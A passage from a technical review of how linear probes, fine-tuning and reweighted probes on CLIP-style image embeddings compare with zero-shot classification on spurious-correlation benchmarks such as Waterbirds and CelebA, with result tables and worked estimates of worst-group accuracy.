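Newer models have raised the zero-shot baseline that a probe has to beat. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* covers 194 public models and reports an average zero-shot worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 87.0% for SigLIP and 86.4% for SigLIP 2, compared with 70.6% for models trained on OpenAI's data. The best SigLIP model scored 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars. Models with larger training sets tended to score higher on both benchmarks (rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.41), but larger models tended to score higher only on CelebA (0.48, compared with 0.05 on UrbanCars).

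The study trained no probes, but the normal-distribution model gives a rough idea of how they would do on CelebA. An ordinary probe would classify 87% of blond men correctly only if hair color were so easy to read that a classifier with balanced groups would be right 98% of the time. Inconsistent labels make that unlikely, so an ordinary probe on SigLIP embeddings would probably still do worse than the zero-shot classifier.

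Across datasets, linear probes do worse than zero-shot CLIP more often when zero-shot worst-group accuracy is high. The 2022 experiment by Zhang and Ré has 11 comparisons of worst-group accuracy, and the experiments on MetaShift, BAR, BFFHQ, UrbanCars, COCO gender and newer Waterbirds models add 17, excluding training sets without counterexamples. The probe did worse in 7 of the 10 comparisons where zero-shot worst-group accuracy was above 60%, and in 2 of the 18 where it was below 60%. Several of these comparisons share a dataset and a zero-shot score, so they are far from independent.

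Part of this relationship is arithmetic, since a prompt that happens to work well raises the zero-shot score and the drop from it by the same amount. A weak prompt lowers both, as may have happened with UrbanCars.

The zero-shot score is also a poor predictor of whether a probe will help when the encoder and the strength of the correlation are the same. LAION CLIP starts at 51.3% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on COCO gender, and in both training sets 95% of the backgrounds match the class, yet the probe gains 10 points on Waterbirds and loses 25 on COCO gender. On CIFAR-10.02, where the group hardly predicts the class, the ViT-L/14 probe improved on a zero-shot score that was already 72.0%. The starting score seems to matter less than how strongly the attribute predicts the class and how easily a probe can read the attribute and the class from the embedding.

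## Full fine-tuning compared with zero-shot

A linear probe uses the embedding unchanged, while full fine-tuning also changes the encoder, which could make the class easier to read from the embedding or strengthen the shortcut. In tests of zero-shot classification, probing and fine-tuning on the same encoder, fine-tuning fell below zero-shot slightly less often than probing did. Those tests do not include CelebA, where probing fell furthest below zero-shot.

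### Training only the projection layers

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023), Yang, Nushi and colleagues froze both of CLIP's encoders and trained only the projection layers. This projection is linear in the Vision Transformer, so if each class has a single text embedding, the trained classifier is still a linear rule on frozen features. The experiment is therefore closer to probing than to full fine-tuning.

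On Waterbirds, they compared training these layers with ERM and with CLIP's own contrastive loss, for which they turned each label into a caption such as "A photo of a waterbird". They also tested group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which uses group labels to minimize the loss on the worst group. Their own correction adds terms to CLIP's loss that separate the classes from the backgrounds, through either the text or the images. For every method, they stopped at the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation images, so even the ERM results depend partly on group labels.

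| Method | RN-50, worst group | RN-50, average | ViT-L/14 (336 pixels), worst group | ViT-L/14 (336 pixels), average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 44.9 | 90.8 | 34.0 | 88.5 |
| ERM | 54.4 | 93.5 | 58.1 | 96.8 |
| CLIP's own loss | 77.1 | 81.3 | 89.7 | 97.2 |
| Group DRO | 73.7 | 83.3 | 90.8 | 94.1 |
| Correction through text | 77.5 | 84.7 | 89.7 | 97.1 |
| Correction through images | 77.5 | 83.2 | 90.5 | 96.9 |

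ERM beat zero-shot on the worst group with both backbones. The corrected methods beat ERM by a wide margin but barely beat CLIP's own contrastive loss without the correction, so most of their advantage over ERM came from that loss, not the added terms. The Vision Transformer result also suggests that a linear classifier on the model's frozen features can reach 89.7% accuracy on the worst group and 97.2% on average. That worst-group accuracy is far higher than that of any ordinary Waterbirds probe described so far.

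Yang and colleagues also give zero-shot accuracy for all four groups, which helps explain the ERM gains:

| Zero-shot accuracy | RN-50 | ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 93.4 | 99.3 |
| Landbirds on water | 44.9 | 90.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 59.0 | 34.0 |
| Waterbirds on water | 91.6 | 55.6 |

With RN-50, zero-shot accuracy is low for waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so the classifier relies heavily on the background. With ViT-L/14, it is low for waterbirds on both backgrounds, which looks more like a misplaced threshold. Under the normal-distribution model used earlier for CelebA, moving only the threshold would raise ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 34% to about 67%, more than ERM achieved, but RN-50's only from 45% to 52%. ERM's 24-point gain with ViT-L/14 may therefore be due more to the weakness of the zero-shot prompts than to what the model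 learned about birds.

The second dataset came from a search for shortcuts in ImageNet. Yang and colleagues used an object detector to find what else was in the photographs, then compared CLIP's accuracy on a class with and without each object. RN-50 recognized baby pacifiers far less often when there was no baby in the picture, and most often mistook them for water bottles. They then trained on these two classes alone, with the same stopping rule:

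| Method, RN-50 | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 30.8 | 73.7 |
| ERM | 96.2 | 94.9 |
| CLIP's own loss | 91.7 | 94.1 |
| Group DRO | 93.1 | 89.6 |
| Correction through text | 96.2 | 94.9 |

Here ERM did exactly as well as the correction. The scores are consistent with a group of 26 photographs, of which zero-shot classified 8 correctly and ERM 25. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so about half of the pacifier images would have no baby in them. If the proportion is similar in the training set, this group is not rare, and ERM is unlikely to learn to use the baby as a shortcut.

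ERM's worst-group accuracy is higher than its average accuracy, so it cannot be the lowest group accuracy on the images used for that average. It may be the accuracy of whichever group was worst before training. If the Waterbirds results follow the same convention, the 54.4% for RN-50 is the accuracy on landbirds on water, and accuracy on waterbirds on land could have fallen without affecting the worst-group score. The ViT-L/14 result is more reliable because waterbirds on land were already the worst group before training.

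Yang and colleagues left out CelebA because zero-shot CLIP was no less accurate on blond men than on other people. This agrees with the earlier evidence that blond men are often not the zero-shot classifier's worst group. But it also means they skipped the dataset where training could have reduced accuracy the most.

### How a random head can distort the encoder

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how fine-tuning can damage a good encoder. They analyze a model with a linear encoder $B$ and a linear classifier, or *head*, $v$. Its output for an input $x$ is $v^\top Bx$, and training minimizes the squared error. Let $r_i=v^\top Bx_i-y_i$ be the error on training example $i$. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the features of a new input $z$ by

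$$\Delta B\,z=-2\eta\,v\sum_i r_i\,(x_i^\top z).$$

Fine-tuning changes features only in directions that the training data cover. If $z$ is perpendicular to every training example $x_i$, each product $x_i^\top z$ is zero, so the features of $z$ stay the same.

The initial head matters because the errors $r_i$ drive the change. Fine-tuning usually starts from a random head, which gives large errors even when the encoder is excellent. Training then changes both the encoder and the head until they fit the training data. The final head suits the changed features, but inputs outside the training data still have features close to the old ones. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*.

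A small example based on theirs shows the effect. Suppose the correct output is $x_1+x_2$. The encoder computes $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$, and the head multiplies the result by $v$, so the correct head is $v=1$. In every training example, $x_2=0$. A probe keeps the encoder fixed, learns $v=1$, and is correct on every input. Fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ until $vb_1=1$, but $b_2$ stays at 1 because its gradient is always zero.

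With very small steps, $v^2-b_1^2$ stays constant during training, so a head that starts at $v=0$ ends at $v=0.79$, with $b_1=1.27$. The model then fits the training data perfectly but gives 0.79 instead of 1 for the input $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$. A head that starts at $v=2$ gives 1.82 for that input. A head that starts at the probe's solution has no error, so nothing changes.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They give a lower bound on the error of fine-tuning from a random or zero head, which holds at every point in training when the test data include directions missing from the training data. If the pretrained features are good enough, fine-tuning has a higher error than the probe throughout training, so stopping early cannot fix the problem. LP-FT, which starts fine-tuning from a trained probe, avoids the distortion when the features are perfect.

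"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" compares the methods on ten shifted test sets, such as photographs for a classifier trained on sketches. Average accuracy was 59.3% for fine-tuning, 66.2% for probing and 68.9% for LP-FT, which trains a probe first and then fine-tunes the whole model. On new images like the training images, fine-tuning was better than probing, at 85.1% compared with 82.9%. When the stopping point was chosen using the shifted test data, fine-tuning rose only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for a probe chosen in the same way. Fine-tuning beat probing on two test sets that closely copy the training data, and also when the pretrained encoder was weaker.

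The evidence is less clear for the mechanism than for the difference in accuracy. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved features by an average distance of 0.0188 for animal types in the training data and 0.0167 for new types. The second distance is only 11% smaller, whereas in the theory's extreme case features outside the training data do not move at all. LP-FT moved both sets of features by about 0.001.

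These experiments do not include zero-shot classification, but Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *StarFT*, report it for ViT-B/16 on four of the same test sets. All the trained models in this table learned from ImageNet:

| Method | ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | ImageNet-R (art, cartoons) | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A (hard photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, Kim and colleagues | 61.9 | 77.7 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
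| Probe, Kumar and colleagues | 69.7 | 70.6 | 46.4 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuning, Kumar and colleagues | 71.5 | 52.4 | 40.5 | 27.8 |
| Fine-tuning, Kim and colleagues | 71.7 | 71.3 | 49.1 | 44.5 |

On these shifts between datasets, the probe scored below zero-shot on three of the four test sets, and the model fine-tuned by Kumar and colleagues fell much further below zero-shot on the same three. The other fine-tuned model stayed close to the probe, so the result depends heavily on the fine-tuning recipe. The comparison assumes that both papers used the same pretrained model. Kim and colleagues describe theirs as trained on LAION, but *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reprints these results and labels the model as OpenAI's.

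The choice of optimizer can make such a difference. Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 from a random head on five datasets, including Waterbirds. Average accuracy on the shifted test data was 67.9% with SGD and 8.1 points higher with AdamW, an optimizer that scales the step for each weight separately. SGD did almost as well as AdamW when they froze the encoder's first layer, which has less than 1% of the weights. Large changes to that layer therefore caused much of the damage in the SGD runs, so fine-tuning can damage an encoder for reasons other than a random head.

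### Does the argument apply to rare groups?

The theorem is about test data with directions that are missing from the training data. Waterbirds on land are rare in the standard training set but not missing, and CelebA's training set has 1,387 blond men. The parts of a rare image are also common in other training images. A waterbird on land has a bird like those in the 1,057 images of waterbirds on water and a background like those in the 3,498 images of landbirds on land.

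CLIP's image embeddings seem to combine an object and its background roughly additively. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* compared the embedding of an object on a background with the sum of the embeddings of the object alone and the background alone. Over 300,000 composite images, the mean cosine similarity was 0.82 for a CLIP ViT-B/16 and 0.91 for a SigLIP 2 model, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for encoders of the same size trained on ImageNet labels. These figures probably overstate how additive the embeddings are, because the embeddings of natural images all lie within a narrow cone, which by itself makes their cosine similarities high.

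If the parts do add up, the gradient formula instead predicts that training does change the features of rare groups, but mostly through images from other groups. Waterbirds on water push the features of a waterbird on land towards the right class because they share its bird type, while the more numerous landbirds on land push them towards the wrong class because they share its background. The group's own 56 images are 1.2% of the terms in the sum, although they carry more weight later, when the model has fitted the other images and the errors on these 56 remain large. The problem would then be reliance on the background, which a probe can also have, rather than features that training failed to change.

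*Freeze then Train* (2022) tests more directly whether training an encoder harms the features that rare groups need. It trained image networks by ERM, fitted a new linear classifier to equal numbers of images from each group, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier fitted in the same way to the network's initial features. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, ERM training helped less as noise made the class's own features less predictive of the training label. On Waterbirds, with enough noise, ERM training made the features worse than the initial ones. Damage to the encoder can therefore hurt groups present in training, at least when the labels are unreliable.

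Starting fine-tuning from a probe (LP-FT) does not remove the shortcut either. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) argue in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* that limiting distortion is not enough, because networks also tend to prefer simple features such as backgrounds and textures. They tested this with images that pair a CIFAR-10 photograph with a handwritten digit. The digit matched the photograph's class in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. Probing, fine-tuning and LP-FT were all susceptible to using the digit.

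Trivedi and colleagues also show why the quality of the probe matters for LP-FT. They trained CLIP RN-50 on sketches and tested it on other kinds of pictures. Accuracy was 80.1% with a probe, 45.2% with fine-tuning with a head trained from scratch, and 79.9% with LP-FT, which avoided the drop by staying close to the probe. On a dataset where the probe relies on the background, staying close to it could preserve that reliance, which lowers worst-group accuracy.

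### Newer fine-tuning methods

StarFT, Kim and colleagues' method, is meant to stop fine-tuning from strengthening shortcuts. It fine-tunes both encoders with CLIP's contrastive loss on captions made from the class names. For each image, it also adds phrases from a language model's list, such as "in the mountains", to the captions. A penalty then keeps the fine-tuned model's similarities between the image and the altered captions of other classes close to those of the original model.

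They trained on ImageNet and then classified three other datasets from text prompts. PACS has seven kinds of object in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and those four styles are its groups. The table includes FLYP (Finetune Like You Pretrain), which uses the same contrastive loss without the penalty:

| Dataset and measure | Zero-shot | Ordinary fine-tuning | FLYP | StarFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
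| Waterbirds, worst group | 25.9 | 27.1 | 21.5 | 40.2 |
| Waterbirds, average | 87.1 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 90.1 |
| PACS, worst group | 87.4 | 87.6 | 86.0 | 89.1 |
| PACS, average | 93.0 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-10.02, worst group | 47.0 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10.02, average | 87.0 | 85.7 | 88.2 | 90.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning did not lower worst-group accuracy on any of the three, and FLYP lowered it slightly on two. If waterbirds on land are the worst group, ordinary fine-tuning classified about 8 more of the 642 photographs correctly than zero-shot CLIP, FLYP 28 fewer and StarFT 92 more. None of these models trained on Waterbirds, so they could not learn its link between birds and backgrounds. The results therefore show how training on ImageNet affects later zero-shot classification, not what happens when a model is fine-tuned on the biased dataset itself.

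Morelli and colleagues did fine-tune on the dataset they tested, but it was FMoW, the collection of satellite images. Their method, SAE-FT, first trains a sparse autoencoder on the original model's image representations. During fine-tuning, it penalizes changes that the autoencoder's dictionary cannot express, and also penalizes concepts that were inactive in the original representation of an image. Worst-group accuracy on the shifted test set, with OpenAI's ViT-B/16, was as follows:

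| Method | Worst group, FMoW |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 18.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.2 |
| StarFT | 41.0 |
| SAE-FT | 42.8 |
| Simple penalty on any change in the representation | 42.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning more than doubled the zero-shot score, and neither special method improved much on that. The simple penalty matched SAE-FT, so the dictionary of concepts brought no measurable benefit here. Zhang and Ré's probe also doubled zero-shot worst-group accuracy on FMoW with RN-50, from a lower starting point.

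Morelli and colleagues also measured how much ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet changes CLIP's representations. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same images and equals 1 when the arrangements match. CKA between the original and fine-tuned models was 0.40, and only 19% of the active concepts stayed the same. But Kim and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet barely changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, so a large change in the encoder does not necessarily cause a large loss for a rare group.

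### Fine-tuning and probing on the same encoders

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* provides the closest comparison. It reports worst-group accuracy for zero-shot classification, a probe and LP-FT with the same encoders and datasets. The zero-shot score is the same for both versions of a training set, so the choice of prompt cannot explain the differences between the trained methods.

| Encoder and dataset | Zero-shot | Probe, 95% matching | LP-FT, 95% matching | Probe, 100% matching | LP-FT, 100% matching |
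|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION CLIP ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 51.3 | 61.6 | 72.6 | 24.5 | 23.8 |
| LAION CLIP ConvNeXt, Waterbirds | 47.2 | 57.1 | 73.9 | 31.3 | 18.7 |
| SigLIP 2, Waterbirds | 50.9 | 67.4 | 70.3 | 21.9 | 19.4 |
| LAION CLIP ViT-B/16, COCO gender | 48.3 | 23.4 | 54.2 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| SigLIP 2, COCO gender | 64.2 | 32.3 | 41.2 | 9.3 | 6.2 |

When 5% of the training images were counterexamples to the shortcut, the probe fell below zero-shot in two of five comparisons and LP-FT did so in one. LP-FT beat the probe in all five, by 3 to 31 points. Without counterexamples, both methods fell below zero-shot in every comparison, and LP-FT did worse than the probe, slightly in some cases and clearly in others. Updating the encoder seems to help when the training data contain some counterexamples, and to do a little more harm than probing alone when they contain none.

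In the one reversal, LAION CLIP on COCO gender, fine-tuning had higher worst-group accuracy than zero-shot (54.2% compared with 48.3%) but lower average accuracy on the balanced test set (60.3% compared with 71.4%). LP-FT starts from a trained probe, so these results do not show how fine-tuning from a randomly initialized head would compare.

On CelebA, the available evidence suggests that fine-tuning would also fall below zero-shot. The projection layers that You and colleagues trained, and the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned without CLIP's pretraining, all had lower worst-group accuracy than most published zero-shot classifiers. Fine-tuning minimizes the same average loss as a probe, so the 48-to-1 ratio of non-blond to blond men affects it too.

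Fine-tuning could still overcome those odds by making hair color easier to read from the embedding. In the normal-distribution model, Zhang and Ré's average accuracy corresponds to an embedding from which a classifier with balanced groups would be right 90% of the time. To bring ERM's accuracy on blond men up to their RN-50 zero-shot score of 74%, fine-tuning would have to raise that 90% to 96%, which would be hard with inconsistent labels. Balancing the classes would lower the odds, but LaBonte (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that common ways of doing so can reduce worst-group accuracy as fine-tuning continues.

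## Reweighting the probe's training data

Unlike fine-tuning, reweighting keeps the embedding and the linear form of the classifier, and changes only how much each training example counts. If a reweighted probe recovers the worst group, the embedding already allowed a good linear rule, and the proportions of the training data were part of the reason ordinary training didn't find it. The best reweighted CLIP probes classify about 90% of the worst CelebA group correctly, compared with 12% to 47% for ordinary probes. The separate effects of balancing the classes and balancing the groups within them are harder to determine, because no published CLIP experiment seems to compare a class-balanced probe with an otherwise identical ordinary one.

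### Weights and offsets

A reweighted probe minimizes a weighted version of the usual loss,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i\,\bigl[-\log p(y_i\mid u_i)\bigr].$$

Class weighting sets $\omega_i=n/(K n_{y_i})$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $n_y$ the number of examples in class $y$. Group weighting sets $\omega_i=n/(G n_{g_i})$, with $G$ groups of size $n_g$. If nobody has labeled the groups, researchers can infer them, for example from clusters or an earlier classifier's errors, and use the same formula. They can also draw rare examples more often (upsampling), which has the same effect as weighting on average, or discard examples from the larger classes or groups (subsampling).

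In CelebA, group weighting gives a blond man a weight of 29.3 and a blond woman 1.8, while class weighting gives both 3.35. In Waterbirds, class weighting lowers the odds against a waterbird on land but raises the odds against a landbird on water from 5.7:1 to 19:1. Class weighting alone should therefore help waterbirds on land and hurt landbirds on water.

*Logit adjustment* adds an offset to the scores instead of a weight to the loss. If $s_k$ is the score for class $k$ and $\pi_k$ is that class's share of the training data, the loss for an example of class $y$ is

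$$-\log\frac{\exp(s_y+\tau\ln\pi_y)}{\sum_k\exp(s_k+\tau\ln\pi_k)},$$

where $\tau$ is usually 1. The offset applies only during training. It accounts for the class frequencies, so the scores only have to represent the evidence in the image.

For a probe with an unpenalized intercept, training with class logit adjustment is the same as training an ordinary probe and then subtracting $\tau\ln\pi_k$ from each class's intercept. It therefore moves the threshold and leaves the weight vectors unchanged, whereas class weighting can change both.

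### Adding the corrections one at a time

Zhu and colleagues apply logit adjustment to groups, which their method first has to infer. Let the rows of $Z$ be the text embeddings of the class names. The method removes these directions from each image embedding by multiplying it by

$$\Pi=I-Z^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}Z.$$

A probe trained on what remains has to rely more on other features that predict the class, such as the background. The method treats the images this probe misclassifies as the minority group of their class, which gives four inferred groups for two classes.

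A second probe then learns a weight vector $w_g$ for each inferred group, with $\ln\beta_g$ as the offset, where $\beta_g$ is the group's share of the training data. The final weight vector for a class is the sum of its groups' vectors, so the result is still an ordinary linear classifier on the original embedding. In Waterbirds, each class has roughly one vector for land and one for water, so the background's contribution is about the same in both sums and cancels when the classifier compares the classes.

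Zhu and colleagues' proof that this classifier minimizes the error averaged over groups has a gap. If $h_g$ is the group score of a probe trained without the offset, the best rule compares sums of $\exp(h_g-\ln\beta_g)$, but the proof uses sums of $h_g-\ln\beta_g$ instead. The two rules agree when each score is the sum of the evidence for the class and the evidence for the background, but not in general.

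Their experiment with RN-50 shows what each part contributes to worst-group accuracy:

| Version of the probe | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe (ERM) | 7.9 | 11.9 | 75.4 |
| Groups inferred with the projection, no frequency offset | 54.4 | 29.4 | 86.2 |
| Groups inferred without the projection, with the offset | 81.6 | 70.0 | 89.2 |
| Groups inferred with the projection, with the offset | 84.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
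| True groups, with the offset | 86.8 | 91.5 | 91.3 |

The Waterbirds and CelebA figures in the first row were almost certainly copied from Zhang and Ré, so comparisons among the other four versions are safer.

Adding the frequency offset to the version with projection raised worst-group accuracy by 62 points on CelebA, 30 on Waterbirds and 5 on MetaShift. Most of this should be a change of threshold. Without the offset, each group's log frequency ends up in its scores, and summing the groups carries it over to the class. If the background cancels as intended, the classifier then behaves as if the odds against class 1 were

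$$\sqrt{\frac{n_{0,a}\,n_{0,b}}{n_{1,a}\,n_{1,b}}}$$

for both values $a$ and $b$ of the attribute, where $n_{0,a}$ is the number of training images with class 0 and attribute $a$. With the true group sizes, this gives 12 to 1 against blond hair, 3.3 to 1 against waterbirds and 1.6 to 1 against cats. The gains from the offset come in the same order. The equivalence is only approximate here, because these probes have no separate intercept and start from the zero-shot weights.

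The projection mattered mainly on CelebA, where it added 21 points. It helps the method find the minority examples. On Waterbirds, the method found 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set, and 44% of the images it flagged belonged to that group. JTT, which flags the errors of an ordinary classifier, found 44 of the 56, but only 24% of its flagged images were from that group. Flagging zero-shot errors found 26 of the 56, and 16% of the flagged images were from that group. Replacing the inferred groups with the true ones added at most 2.5 points on any dataset.

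MetaShift adds little to the comparison because the three versions with inferred groups differ by at most three images. Their scores correspond to classifying 56, 58 and 59 of the 65 outdoor cats correctly.

The method does not need group labels for training, but Zhu and colleagues used them on the validation images to choose the epoch and $\tau$. With $\tau$ fixed at 1, worst-group accuracy was 82.7% on Waterbirds, 91.1% on CelebA and 89.8% on MetaShift, so the choice of $\tau$ made little difference.

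More flexible models did not do consistently better. With the same method, a two-layer network scored 83.4%, 90.4% and 90.1% on the three datasets, and full fine-tuning scored 83.7%, 91.8% and 89.5%. When the training data is suitably weighted, a linear probe on the frozen RN-50 embedding does about as well as full fine-tuning.

### Balanced probes in other experiments

Zhang and Ré and Dai and Joshi also trained balanced probes, under the name deep feature reweighting (DFR). Zhang and Ré inferred the groups for Waterbirds and CelebA by clustering the embeddings, while Dai and Joshi used the true groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

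| Probe | ResNet, Waterbirds | ResNet, CelebA | Vision Transformer, Waterbirds | Vision Transformer, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré, ordinary | 7.9 | 11.9 | 65.9 | 28.3 |
| Zhang and Ré, subsampled | 63.9 | 76.9 | 51.9 | 76.3 |
| Zhang and Ré, upsampled | 51.3 | 89.6 | 65.9 | 83.7 |
| Dai and Joshi, ordinary | 61.4 | 38.9 | 72.3 | 47.2 |
| Dai and Joshi, balanced | 80.4 | 89.8 | 85.7 | 89.4 |
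| Zhu and colleagues, inferred groups | 84.3 | 91.1 | 87.2 | 90.4 |

Balancing reversed all three of the drops in the 2022 experiment. Each balanced probe scored higher than Zhang and Ré's zero-shot classifier on the same dataset and backbone, including the higher of their two zero-shot figures for Waterbirds. (The two RN-50 Waterbirds scores are the ones swapped in their appendix.)

The same balancing procedure lowered worst-group accuracy on two other datasets. On CIFAR-10.02 with RN-50, where the group hardly predicts the class, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 45.0% with subsampling and 38.5% with upsampling. On Living-17, it fell from 53.3% to 46.7% and 44.0%, respectively. Zhang and Ré inferred the groups in both datasets from zero-shot errors, so inaccurate groups may partly explain the drop. Still, these results make it unlikely that rebalancing improves probes in general.

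The doubts about the 2022 probes apply less to Dai and Joshi's comparison, because their ordinary probes did much better. With the two backbones, balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy by 19 and 13 points on Waterbirds, and by 51 and 42 points on CelebA. Average accuracy on CelebA fell by about four points with both backbones, as expected when a probe no longer uses sex to predict hair color.

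Balancing also worked for other CelebA attributes. Dai and Joshi trained balanced probes for 29 attributes that are unevenly distributed between men and women, and more than 25 of the probes reached a worst-group accuracy above 75%. For brown hair, minority-group accuracy rose from 76.8% with an ordinary probe to 95.4% with a balanced one.

Dai and Joshi's two kinds of probe may differ in more than the weights. DFR normally averages ten logistic regressions, each fitted to a group-balanced part of the validation set (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*). If Dai and Joshi followed that procedure, their balanced probe used different training data and a different optimizer from their ordinary probe, which they trained for one epoch.

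Balancing can also make up for incomplete training. In the toy model, an ordinary probe's first gradient step favors the spurious coordinate. Balancing the groups removes that coordinate's average relationship with the class, so the first step already points in a good direction. A balanced probe that stops early can therefore succeed where an ordinary probe would need more steps. The recovery from 7.9% on Waterbirds shows that the embedding contains a good rule, but an ordinary probe trained to convergence might also have found it.

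### Balancing only the classes

The closest result to the missing comparison comes from Mertia and colleagues, whose class-weighted probe reached 73.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Ordinary Vision Transformer probes in other papers reached 57% to 72%. Class weighting may therefore have added a few points, but the backbones and training recipes also differ. Mertia and colleagues report no unweighted probe and did not test CelebA.

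Their UrbanCars results are more informative about group imbalance because the two classes are the same size, so class weighting changes nothing. The probe's overall accuracy was 81.2%. Its worst-group accuracy was 68.6% when only the background was mismatched, 65.3% when only the second object was, and 38.7% when both were. Accuracy can therefore differ widely between groups even when the classes are balanced.

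Mertia and colleagues learned a linear map that pushes apart the embeddings of very similar training images from different classes. They selected 986 of the 16 million cross-class pairs, without using labels for the background or the second object. Of the selected pairs, 94.8% shared a background or a second object, compared with 18.1% of all pairs. A linear classifier on the transformed embeddings scored 81.2% when both attributes were mismatched, so the original embedding again contained the information needed for a better rule.

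More direct comparisons of class and group balancing exist for ordinary image networks. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, fine-tuned ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, and Izmailov and colleagues ran similar experiments. Both report worst-group accuracy:

| Training | Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues | CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues | CelebA, Izmailov and colleagues, full training | CelebA, Izmailov and colleagues, early stopping |
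|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5 | 79.7 | 44 | Not listed |
| Class weighting | 86.1 | 82.9 | 46 | 77 |
| Group weighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 49 | 84 |
| Class subsampling | 82.4 | 79.9 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | Not listed | Not listed |

In the experiment by Idrissi and colleagues, class weighting added only 3.2 points on CelebA, about the size of the error bars. But they tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the best by worst-group validation accuracy. Ordinary training therefore already reached 79.7%, which left little room for improvement. In the other experiment, weighting made hardly any difference after full training, but combining either kind of weighting with early stopping gave much higher scores.

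According to Idrissi and colleagues, example weights can lose their effect when a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly. Unpenalized logistic regression then converges towards the boundary with the largest margin, which is the same for any positive weights. Subsampling can change this boundary by removing examples that determine the margin. The proof covers only linear classifiers, but their networks behaved similarly.

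Class balancing can also lower worst-group accuracy. LaBonte fine-tuned ConvNeXt networks on CelebA and found that class weighting and class upsampling lost their early advantage as training continued. The networks probably memorized the blond men, whose images appeared far more often under upsampling and counted far more under weighting. On Waterbirds, class subsampling lowered worst-group accuracy because it discards about 70% of the landbirds, leaving about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. On CelebA, it keeps every blond man and had the highest worst-group accuracy of the class-balancing methods, at 74.1%.

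These failures may not occur with a CLIP probe on CelebA. The probe is unlikely to fit every training face, so the example weights should still affect the minimum of the loss. On the much smaller Waterbirds training set, a weakly penalized probe could come closer to fitting every image and lose some of the benefit of weighting. Discarding landbirds on water should also harm a probe.

Experiments that retrain only a network's last layer are closer to probing, since they also fit a linear classifier to fixed features. LaBonte tested both linear probes and full fine-tuning on ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, and reports that class balancing greatly raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA. The earlier *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) found that retraining the last layer on class-balanced held-out data nearly matched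 group balancing on Waterbirds. This is expected if the held-out images came from the standard validation set, where balancing the classes also balances the groups because each class is evenly divided between land and water backgrounds.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to which kind of balancing works. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that every class-balancing method had nearly the same average accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, and that the choice of group-balancing method affected how well DFR worked.

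### How far the two imbalances can be separated

The normal-distribution model of hair color gives an estimate for CelebA. Class weighting leaves odds of 8.4 to 1 against blond hair for men and 1.8 to 1 in favor of it for women. Group weighting makes the odds even for both. With the same $d=2.57$ as before, the model gives:

| Accuracy in the model (%) | Ordinary probe | Class weighting | Group weighting |
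|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 41.2 | 67.5 | 90.1 |
| Blond women | 80.0 | 93.6 | 90.1 |
| Non-blond men | 99.7 | 98.3 | 90.1 |
| Non-blond women | 95.8 | 85.3 | 90.1 |
| Average | 94.7 | 91.7 | 90.1 |

The last column is close to the worst-group scores of the best balanced probes, which range from 89% to 92%. In the model, full balancing raises accuracy on blond men by 49 points, and class weighting alone raises it by 26. Balancing men and women within each class first, while keeping the classes unequal, raises accuracy from 41.2% to 72.8%, which leaves only 17 points for class balancing. Class imbalance therefore accounts for 17 to 26 points and group imbalance for 23 to 32, depending on which is corrected first. These ranges cover only the fall to the model's 41%, not the further fall to the 11.9% that Zhang and Ré measured.

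Training four probes to convergence on the same RN-50 embeddings would replace this estimate with a measurement. One would use no example weights, one class weights, one group weights, and one the weights $\omega_i=n_{y_i}/(2n_{g_i})$, which balance men and women within each class but keep the class sizes. Tuning the unweighted probe's threshold on the validation images would show how much of the recovery requires changing the probe's weight vector.

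## Probes trained on few examples

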